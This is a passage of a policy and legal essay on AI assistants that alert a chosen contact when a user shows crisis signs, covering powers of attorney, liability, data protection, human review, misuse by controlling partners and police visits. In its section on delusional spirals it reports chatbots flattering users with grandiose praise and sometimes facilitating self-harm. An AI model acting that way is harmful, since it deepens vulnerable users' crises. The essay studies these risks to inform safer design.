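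A power of attorney can also be *springing*, meaning that it takes effect only when the principal loses capacity. Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026) describes a Kentucky woman whose agent could act once her treating physician had certified her mental incapacity in writing. This settles who judges incapacity, but Ana has no physician available to certify hers at 2 a.m.

The formalities vary by state. Under the 2006 model law, the principal must sign the document or direct someone to sign it in their presence, and the document may be electronic. A notary's acknowledgement is optional but creates a presumption that the signature is genuine. Texas requires an acknowledgement, and some states require witnesses. Hook and Johnson recommend two unrelated witnesses in every state, partly because the witnesses can later testify that the principal had capacity. The model law doesn't apply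 to medical decisions, which require a separate document.

Ana's typed instruction had no signature or witness. A valid durable power of attorney would keep the authority in force during her illness, but it might still end if she objected. Under the American Law Institute's rule, a principal can revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent, even if the two had agreed otherwise, and the section on revocation does not mention capacity.

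### Who holds Ana's mandate

The assistant cannot hold the mandate in the legal sense, because an agent has to be a person or an organisation that can agree to the role. Desai and Riedl conclude that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human, so agency law does not explain their relationship. In practice, the provider's terms of service usually govern the arrangement.

The provider could be Ana's agent, since companies often act as agents, but it would then owe her a duty of loyalty, which is hard to infer from standard terms. OpenAI writes its Trusted Contact notices in its own name ("We recently detected a conversation"). It therefore looks more like a company making a disclosure the user has permitted than like the user's agent.

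An AI system needs only the user's permission to send a short message for them, such as a text to a sister, because the message doesn't change the user's legal position. Agency law matters most for acts that do, such as purchases. Permission can also remain valid after the user loses capacity, just as a surgeon can rely on a consent form that the patient signed before being anaesthetised.

Ana's sister could hold wider authority under a durable power of attorney. She can accept the role, talk to the bank and answer in court for what she does, and the assistant would only have to tell her that something was wrong. But a person who grants a power of attorney can normally still act for herself, so Ana could go on spending.

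If Ana ran an open model on her own computer, there would be no provider, and perhaps nobody else, to take responsibility for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses treating an AI as property, with its owner held responsible for it, and notes that this fails when the owner dies or cannot be identified. Ana would be alive and easy to identify, but for a few weeks she might be unable to supervise the model.

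Two emergency doctrines don't help Ana, because both concern principals who can't be reached and she replies within seconds. *Agency of necessity*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions, can arise without the principal's consent in narrow circumstances. The traditional example is a ship's master who sells perishable cargo because the owner is out of reach. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a rule that lets an agent appoint a subagent in an emergency when communication with the principal "is not feasible".

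Legal scholars seem to have written little about what happens when the user of an AI agent loses capacity. But Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's commentary, under which the principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can still assess, instruct and dismiss the agent. Ana's arrangement is for nights when she may be unable to assess the agent well, though she can still instruct and dismiss it.

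### AI as a healthcare proxy

Medical ethicists have asked whether AI could make decisions for incapacitated patients, since relatives often guess wrongly what a patient would have chosen. *Robot Surrogates* (2026), a conference talk abstract, asks whether such systems should guide the decision maker, set a default or make the decision themselves. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that began with a proposal to predict a patient's choice from data about the wider population.

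Sim, Quek and Foong (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people in four workshops to train a prototype as their own proxy for future medical care. They report 86.7% agreement with the prototype, and call for oversight and a way to cut the system off. The figure is high for such personal decisions, but these participants could judge whether the prototype had got them right, which a patient who has lost capacity may not be able to do.

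Ana needs much less from her assistant because she has already decided. A prediction might help the assistant interpret a phrase such as "large payments", but should not add to the mandate. MSD Manuals' *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making* states that human healthcare agents normally have broad discretion, with the patient's instructions as guidance. They can sit by the bed, question the doctors and explain themselves to the family afterwards. An assistant can do little of this, so it should do only what Ana's instructions allow.

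### From a suggestion to a blocked payment

The further a mandate reaches, the more specific and formal the consent should be.

| Mandate | What could go wrong | Consent that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest that Ana call her sister | She finds it irritating and ignores it | Turning the feature on |
| Send a fixed notice | Her sister worries about a crisis that isn't happening | A separate yes to the recipient, trigger and wording, plus her sister's acceptance |
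| Share her location | Someone tracks her, or finds only the phone she left in a taxi | A separate yes with a time limit, and a visible sign while sharing is on |
| Answer her sister's questions | The assistant reveals too much or guesses | A short list of permitted facts |
| Write to her employer | A false alarm damages her career | Approval of the exact text, and a person who confirms it that day |
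| Block payments | The rent bounces | A signed arrangement with the bank, or a durable power of attorney held by a person |

Personal agents have made the wider mandates technically possible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps and ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

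Answering questions is riskier than sending a fixed notice, because Ana can read the notice beforehand but can't foresee a conversation. Her sister might reasonably ask whether Ana is taking her medication, whether she has been drinking and who she is with. An assistant that has read years of Ana's messages could answer all three. If it said on Monday that Ana hadn't been drinking and declined to answer on Tuesday, her sister would conclude that Ana had been drinking. It is safer to release the same few facts every time, such as how long Ana has been awake and whether she is replying.

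A message to an employer can be useful, since someone can also lose a job over a week's unexplained absence. But Ana's sister could ring the office and say that Ana is ill, without mentioning a diagnosis, and by then her sister would know whether that was true.

Blocking payments affects people who never agreed to the arrangement, such as a landlord waiting for a deposit. The AI system's connection to the account may also not allow it to block payments. ChatGPT's finance feature can read balances and transactions but cannot control the accounts, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*. Desai and Riedl favour technical limits of this kind because the threat of a lawsuit does not deter software as it does a human agent. Ana could get much of the benefit of blocked payments by agreeing a daily limit with her bank while she is well. The limit would apply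 every night, so nobody would have to judge her capacity, though it would be a nuisance when she moved house.

### Liability for a notice that should not have gone out

Ana's consent is the provider's main defence, and it covers only what she agreed to. If she had lost sleep and made large payments, the provider did what she asked, even if the cause was a house move. But if the software had mistaken a flatmate's late-night use of her tablet for her own, her conditions were never met, and the provider disclosed her affairs without permission. She might then sue for breach of contract or privacy. She would probably receive little compensation for an awkward phone call, but could receive much more if she lost her job.

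She could sue the company but not the assistant, because the assistant has no legal personality. Like any employer, the company is also liable for mistakes its reviewers make at work.

Another reason to keep the mandate narrow is that Ana herself might be liable for what the assistant does. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal may have to compensate a third party even when the agent departed from instructions. If courts extended that rule to software, Ana could have to pay damages if the assistant emailed her boss a false accusation about a colleague while she was too ill to supervise it.

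### Liability for a notice that never came

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, concern a warning that OpenAI did not give. British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argues it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case.

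Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, thinks a duty on AI companies to protect or warn could clarify an uncertain area of law. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that moderators would report many harmless people because they are not clinicians, and that companies might monitor less in order to know less.

A user with an active Trusted Contact has a stronger argument than a stranger, because OpenAI offered her a service and she may have relied on it. For example, her brother might have stopped calling every evening once he accepted the role. Under a general rule of American tort law, someone who takes on a service that protects another person can be liable for performing it carelessly if that person relied on it and was physically harmed. No court seems to have applied this rule to a chatbot's alert.

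OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and promises only that it "may" notify the contact. This weakens such a claim, because a user who has read it can hardly say they expected a rescue within minutes. The disclaimer is a weaker defense if reviewers decided to send a notice and a software fault lost it, since even a cautious user expects the company to send what it has decided to send. In the UK, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

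Other plaintiffs have attacked the product's design. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises lawsuits over suicides. The families allege that ChatGPT was defective because safer alternatives existed, including "robust crisis escalation". Trusted Contact may strengthen that argument against companies without a similar feature, because it shows that one is feasible.

### The legal grounds for using the data

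Under European data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to use any personal data and a further justification to use health data. Ana's bank payments are ordinary personal data, but they become health data once a company uses them to infer that she is manic.

The obvious justification is *explicit consent*, a clear statement about a particular use. A ticked box can be enough if the text beside it names the signs, the recipient and what the recipient will learn, but accepting the general terms of service is not. Consent to an alert about suicide therefore does not cover an alert about mania, and each wider mandate in the table needs separate consent. Dots became available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in December, so this now matters for agents that can act on such inferences.

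Without consent, a company could rely on the vital-interests exception, but it would have to show that the user was incapable of consenting. Advance consent avoids that burden, at least until the user tries to withdraw it.

The contact person's position is different because OpenAI receives her name, email address and perhaps phone number from the user, possibly before she has heard of the feature. OpenAI relies mainly on legitimate interests as its legal basis, but says it may rely on vital interests in exceptional cases involving a serious or imminent threat. This seems reasonable for an email address and a record of whether she accepted. It would be harder to defend if the assistant also answered her questions, because she might mention her own health or details about Ana that Ana had never shared.

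Data protection law gives the user little protection once the notice arrives. It largely exempts what people do in their private lives, so Ana would have no claim under it if her sister told the whole family.

### Whether a human should decide first

OpenAI has a person review every Trusted Contact notice before it goes out. The strongest reason for this is that reviewers can remove most of the false alarms that software produces when crises are rare, such as those set off by song lyrics or a nurse asking about a patient. European law also gives people some protection against decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent can permit such decisions, but the person must still be able to ask for a human to review them. That review is of little use once the contact has read the message, so a human needs to check the notice before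 it is sent.

Human review has drawbacks. Even OpenAI's one-hour target may be too long for someone who has taken an overdose. Review also lets a stranger read some of the user's most private writing, which some users would mind more than an unnecessary text to a friend. A tired reviewer with a long queue may approve whatever the software flags, in which case the review only adds delay.

How much a reviewer contributes depends on the trigger. Talk of suicide needs interpretation, but Ana's trigger is closer to a calculation. An employee who has never met her could only check the figures, and would have to look through her bank account to do so. Her sister is a far better judge, and she receives a fixed notice before anything more serious happens.

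A provider could therefore reasonably skip human review when the user has written a measurable trigger, approved the exact message, and had a few minutes' warning without objecting. It should require a human decision when software has to interpret what the user meant, when the system is authorized to do more than send a fixed message, or when the user says no. The contact can approve steps beyond the message, but someone else has to decide whether to override a refusal, because asking the contact would disclose what the user wants to keep private. OpenAI has reviewers for Trusted Contact but describes none for rules that users write for a Dot, so if Ana had used a Dot, her refusal at 2 a.m. should stand.

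## How the authority can be misused

Ana trusts her sister, so the worst she expects from a needless message is an awkward phone call. Suppose she had instead named a partner who watches her spending and wants to know where she is at all times. If she were packing to leave him and had paid a deposit on a flat, her phone and bank account would also show several nights without sleep and several large payments. The assistant would message him, as she had asked, and he would learn that she was leaving.

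### A partner as the contact person

Research on abusive relationships suggests that a controlling partner could easily arrange to receive a victim's crisis alerts. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) drew on focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors. Many of the abusers described needed no technical skill. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared family plan. Other abusers guessed the victim's password or forced her to reveal it. Someone with that access could switch on an alert scheme and name himself as the contact, or stand over his partner while she did it, and the provider would see a ticked consent box in both cases.

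The study predates today's chatbots, and all the survivors were women, most of whom had left the relationship. More recently, the British charity Refuge (2025) reported that referrals to its specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse rose by 62% in the first nine months of 2025, though greater awareness may explain part of the rise.

How much such a partner gains depends on the mandate. He would learn little from a Trusted Contact notice, which contains no details from the chat, but a great deal from an agent that shared Ana's location or answered questions about her. Freed and colleagues use the term *dual-use* for software that has a legitimate purpose but that abusers can easily turn into spyware, as some do with parental controls and Find My Friends.

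Ana's payment trigger alone would be useful to him. Bellini's *Paying the Price* draws on reports from 158 survivors and 16 financial advocates, and finds that abusers use technology to exploit, monitor, restrict and sabotage a partner's finances. Durable powers of attorney carry a similar risk, because the agent can spend the money of someone who is too ill to read the statements. To limit that risk, the 2006 model law bars an agent from giving away the person's property or changing who gets their life insurance unless the document expressly allows it, and it lets relatives or a caregiver ask a court to review the agent's conduct. Nobody outside Ana's arrangement has a comparable right to question what her assistant tells her contact. A court review also comes too late if the money is already gone or the message has already been read.

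In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) cite Trusted Contact as an example of how a chatbot can lead people to human support, but warn that a guardian who monitors a user "could even be the perpetrator of harm". The warning is the researchers' own rather than a finding from their interviews. They interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners in the summer of 2025, before the feature existed, and asked about young people, whereas Trusted Contact is for adults who pick their own contact. The interviews do support the general point, since some practitioners objected to chatbot replies that sent a child to a parent without first checking whether the parent was safe to talk to.

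Adults can have the same problem. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. For 40% of them, the crisis began with a distressing event involving someone close, such as a death, an infidelity or a family fight. One respondent, whose only support was a boyfriend, wrote, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI". If ChatGPT had asked this person to name a contact, the boyfriend would have been the only option.

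*AI's Next Safety Test*, from the Australian think tank Per Capita, argues that recent safety features do little for people whose danger comes from those around them. OpenAI advises users to choose someone they trust to respond with care, but gives no advice to a user whose partner insists on being chosen. A provider could start by asking at sign-up whether anyone has told the user to turn the feature on, and by offering a domestic abuse helpline. A frightened user will answer no if the partner is in the room, so the provider should ask again some weeks later, at a different time of day.

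An advance consent scheme could also rely on the assistant to notice signs of control, but assistants may not be good at this. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, cite an expert review of four models, two of them built to help with partner violence, which found that 60% of answers about abuse through technology lacked critical safety warnings. They also imagine a woman who asks an assistant to write her partner an apology that includes a promise to keep her location on. To an assistant that doesn't know the background, that looks like an ordinary request for help with a letter.

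### Getting out of the arrangement

The note that OpenAI sends to a removed contact might usefully prompt Ana's sister to call, but it could endanger a user who named a controlling partner under pressure. Karen Levy, quoted by the security writer Schneier in *Intimate Partner Threat*, warns that abusers who expect digital access and suddenly lose it may become more violent or intrusive. Freed likewise does not advise survivors to remove an app immediately, according to KUOW's *Domestic abusers are weaponizing apps and in-home devices to monitor, intimidate victims*.

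OpenAI could let the user decide whether to tell the contact person about the removal. Not telling the contact would protect a user leaving an abuser, but an honest contact would still expect an alert and might check in less often. Part of this problem could be avoided if every contact knew from the start that the role expired after twelve months, because its expiry would not reveal that the user wanted to remove them. A user leaving an abuser would still have to wait for that date, though, and a partner who knew the date could insist on renewal.

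A partner who checks the user's phone would also notice if no contact were listed. Freed and colleagues suggest designs that help victims hide things from someone who uses their device. A provider could similarly stop the notices at the user's request but leave the contact's name in the settings. This would deceive the contact, which is hard to defend as a default but easy to defend for a user who says she is afraid.

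### Turning an alert against the user

An abusive contact may want the alert because it seems to prove that the user is mentally unwell. *Mental health coercion* is abuse that exploits a victim's mental health or treatment, for example through threats to tell the authorities that she is "crazy". VAWnet's *Mental Health and Substance Use Coercion Surveys* (2014) describes a survey on this among callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. NCDVTMH (2020), the centre on domestic violence and mental health that ran the survey with the hotline, gives results for 2,733 people. A partner or ex-partner had called 86% of them crazy, and had threatened to report half of them to the authorities as crazy to keep them from something they wanted or needed, such as custody of their children. These people had called an abuse hotline, so the figures do not describe relationships in general, but many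 victims have clearly faced this threat.

A Trusted Contact notice would make that threat more believable. It comes from a large company and connects the user with suicide in writing, so a father could show it to a family court. He could easily crop OpenAI's caveat about misreadings out of a screenshot. An expiring link would be a little harder to misuse than an email, but he could photograph the page, and an honest contact might need to reread the advice the next morning, after the link has expired.

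The user needs her own evidence. OpenAI says it warns the user that it may notify the contact person, but it doesn't describe a later message confirming that it has. A list in her account of every notice, with its date and exact wording, would let her show that a screenshot was incomplete or false. But if her partner can open the account, he can read the list too.

### Someone else at the keyboard

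Someone other than the account's owner, such as a flatmate, a thief or an ex-partner, could type the words that set off an alert. NNEDV's *A Glimpse From the Field* (2014), a survey of American organisations that help victims of domestic violence, describes abusers who get into a survivor's accounts and send messages in her name. A false alert could frighten a relative or bring the police to the owner's home.

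Human review offers little protection against an impostor, because a reviewer reading a convincing conversation can't easily tell who typed it. The warning that OpenAI promises helps only if the account's owner sees it, and a warning shown only in the chat may reach the impostor instead. Sending a copy to the owner's phone and allowing a few minutes to reply would stop many false alerts, but not if the impostor also has the phone.

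The contact person is probably the best check against misuse, which is a good reason for the notice to ask for a phone call and not automatically trigger anything more serious.

### What the provider stands to gain

A provider can use alerts to protect itself. Once it has sent a notice, it can say that it acted, and responsibility seems to pass to a contact person who may be asleep. Kaveladze and colleagues criticize companies that use hotline referrals to limit their liability, but it would be unfair to assume that OpenAI sends notices for the same reason, especially as it pays people to review each one. OpenAI also has a reason to send too few notices, because a notice may lead a family to ask what ChatGPT had been saying.

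Outsiders cannot tell which pressure is stronger without knowing how many notices go out. OpenAI should publish that number and how often the contact person found that the user was safe. Few notices could mean either careful review or missed crises. To find out which, an auditor would have to read some of the conversations that reviewers decided not to report, which would expose some users' most private writing to another stranger.

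A provider may also widen the trigger after people have agreed to it, as OpenAI has done with its criteria for police reports and parental alerts. Both changes had good reasons, and later ones will too, because after a death people ask why the system did not cover it. If the provider asks users to consent again, many will click "Accept" just to dismiss the question. It would be safer to leave a new trigger off until the user turns it on in the settings, though fewer people would then have it.

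Crisis data also has commercial uses. Pendse and colleagues mention the public criticism of Crisis Text Line for sharing supposedly anonymous data with Loris, a for-profit spin-off that sold customer service software. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement in early 2022 after Politico reported on it. They also cite action by the US Federal Trade Commission against teletherapy companies that shared users' data with advertisers without clear consent. In the best-known case, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million. Data brokers also sell information from mental health apps, in some cases with names, diagnoses and home addresses. US health privacy law often does not cover this information because it did not come from a clinic.

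OpenAI promises to use the contact person's details only to run the feature and keep it secure. The user's record is more sensitive. It shows that software flagged a conversation, that someone read it, and what they decided. A provider should promise not to use this record for advertising or product development, and should delete it after a short, fixed period. The user should be able to keep a copy in case she has to answer a false claim about it. While the record exists, a court can still order its disclosure, whatever the provider has promised.

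### An assistant that helped cause the crisis

Suppose Ana's assistant had spent three nights telling her that her new business would change the world. The assistant would be a poor judge of whether she was manic, and it might be part of the reason she had not slept.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Conversations tended to last longer after such messages, though this is only a correlation. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

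These users came forward because they had been harmed, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how chatbots treat people in general. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model, and newer models may well do better. Moore and colleagues found flattery and delusions in the GPT-5 chats as well, but had too little data to compare the two models.

An assistant that has encouraged a belief should not decide whether the belief is a symptom, because a language model's replies depend on the conversation so far, including its own earlier praise. If Ana's assistant had to judge her state at 2 a.m., it would base its judgment on a conversation in which it had already agreed with her many times.

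A separate model that took no part in the conversation could read it. Moore and colleagues did something similar when they used Google's Gemini to label messages from chats that were mostly with OpenAI's models. Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another. But when two of the researchers checked the labels, they confirmed only 69 of the 81 messages labelled as suicidal and 82 of the 133 labelled as expressing violent thoughts. A second model can therefore help find the relevant conversations, but a person still has to read them.

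A separate judge also doesn't change what the first assistant says next. Among other behaviours, Moore and colleagues looked for chatbots claiming to understand or support the user as nobody else does. If Ana heard that just before her sister rang, she might not pick up. Once the trigger has occurred, the provider should switch her to a model that will encourage her to take the call, or at least instruct the current model to do so. The provider can't do this if her crisis has developed on another company's chatbot.

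Ana's own two signs can be checked without assessing her business. Someone has to assess it only if she objects, and it should not be the assistant that supported the idea.

### What people stop saying

Users may hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen if they mention them. In a survey cited by Pendse and colleagues, some hotline users gave active rescue as a reason for doing so. In a Pew Charitable Trusts survey reported by CBS News, about one in five American adults worried that using 988, the national crisis line, would bring the police or force them into hospital. CBS News also reported data suggesting that this rarely happens, but the fear of it can still keep people quiet.

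Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who have been through a mental health crisis, and calls for an end to interventions without consent. Trans Lifeline runs its own crisis line on that principle, so it was not a neutral investigator, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. A practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study raised a similar concern, that telling children through a chatbot that school staff must report abuse would probably scare them out of seeking help.

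None of this evidence covers alerts to a friend the user has chosen, which should be less frightening than a police visit. But in Ajmani and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents had turned to AI because they feared being judged by other people, in some cases their own family and friends.

ChatGPT could show users whether an alert is switched on, who would receive it and what kind of conversation could trigger it. This would reassure people who never enrolled, and it would show those who did that a bad day at work will not set off a message to their brother. But users who want to avoid an alert could also learn what to leave out, or when to switch to another chatbot. Providers should still give this information, because users can't consent to an alert they don't understand.

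### When the contact person calls the police

A contact person who knows only that a friend has discussed suicide, and who gets no answer at midnight, may well call the emergency services, which in much of the United States send police officers.

Pendse and colleagues, citing an earlier publication, write that 23% of people killed by police in the US between January 2015 and August 2020 were killed during a mental health crisis. The figure probably comes originally from the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings, which starts in January 2015 and records signs of mental illness. If so, it leaves out deaths from other causes, such as restraint, and includes people who had a history of mental illness but may not have been in a crisis when they died.

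The figure is also a share of deaths, so it does not show how dangerous a visit is. The Post has counted roughly 1,000 fatal shootings a year, and 23% of that is about 230 people. American police answer far more mental health calls than that, so any one call is very unlikely to end in a death. But injuries and arrests are presumably more common, and a provider that sends many thousands of alerts can't ignore even a small risk.

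The people who answer emergency calls may have little to offer besides the police. Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) surveyed 911 call centres in a small number of communities. Several centres wanted to handle mental health calls better but lacked money, training, staff or services to refer people to.

The visit may also lead to a hospital stay that neither the user nor the contact person expected. Knopf, of North Carolina Health News, writes that relatives or police often bring people in crisis to an emergency department, where a clinician can ask a court for a commitment order. Disability Rights North Carolina's *Involuntary Commitment in NC* reports that some people then wait there for weeks or months without an appointed lawyer. The group is an advocacy organisation, but it monitored ten emergency departments and did not rely only on complaints. Conditions elsewhere may be better.

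A police visit carries an extra risk in a violent home. In a 2021 survey by the National Domestic Violence Hotline, 25% of survivors who had called the police had been threatened with arrest, and police had arrested 12% even though they had identified themselves as victims. If a user's abusive partner is also her contact person, she might open the door in great distress and find him calmly showing the officers a notice from OpenAI.

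The user could prevent some of these visits by writing a short plan for the provider to attach to the notice. Ana might write that the neighbour downstairs has a key, that a local crisis team will come without the police, and that she would want an ambulance if she had taken anything. OpenAI's notice has no space for this. Such a plan won't help where there is no crisis team, and a frightened person may call 911 anyway. Calling will sometimes be right, because after an overdose a delay is usually more dangerous than a police visit.

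### Whether alerts do more good than harm

Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of alerts sent by an AI assistant. When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, it cited expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide, but it reported no results of its own. The reasoning is plausible, since many of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had friends or family available but turned to AI instead, some because they were afraid of being a burden. An alert would spare them from having to ask for help. But a friend's call prompted by a company's message may not do as much good as the kind of social connection the guidance describes.

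How much concealment would cancel out the benefit depends on two unknown quantities. Let *h* be what an enrolled user who keeps talking openly gains from the alert on average, after subtracting the harm from false alarms and police visits. Let *b* be what a user who stops talking loses, including any help the conversation would have led to. If a share *c* of users stop talking, the scheme does more good than harm when

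(1 − *c*) × *h* > *c* × *b*.

If the benefit of an alert (*h*) equals the benefit of the conversation (*b*), the scheme is worthwhile unless more than half of users go silent. If *b* is three times *h*, that limit falls to a quarter. For some of the people in Moore and colleagues' study, *b* was probably negative, because the conversations were making them worse.

OpenAI could study the effects of Trusted Contact through a randomized trial. Many users have never heard of the feature, so the company could invite a random half of those without a contact to set one up, and let outside researchers compare the two groups. The other half would be no worse off than they are today. If the invited group mentioned suicide less often, the researchers would have to ask users whether they felt better or had started to hide suicidal thoughts. Deaths are rare enough that even a very large trial might not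 show a difference in them, but it could measure distress, emergency visits and whether people had told anyone how they felt. It would reveal much less about coercion, because a woman whose partner made her enrol is unlikely to say so in a survey he might read.
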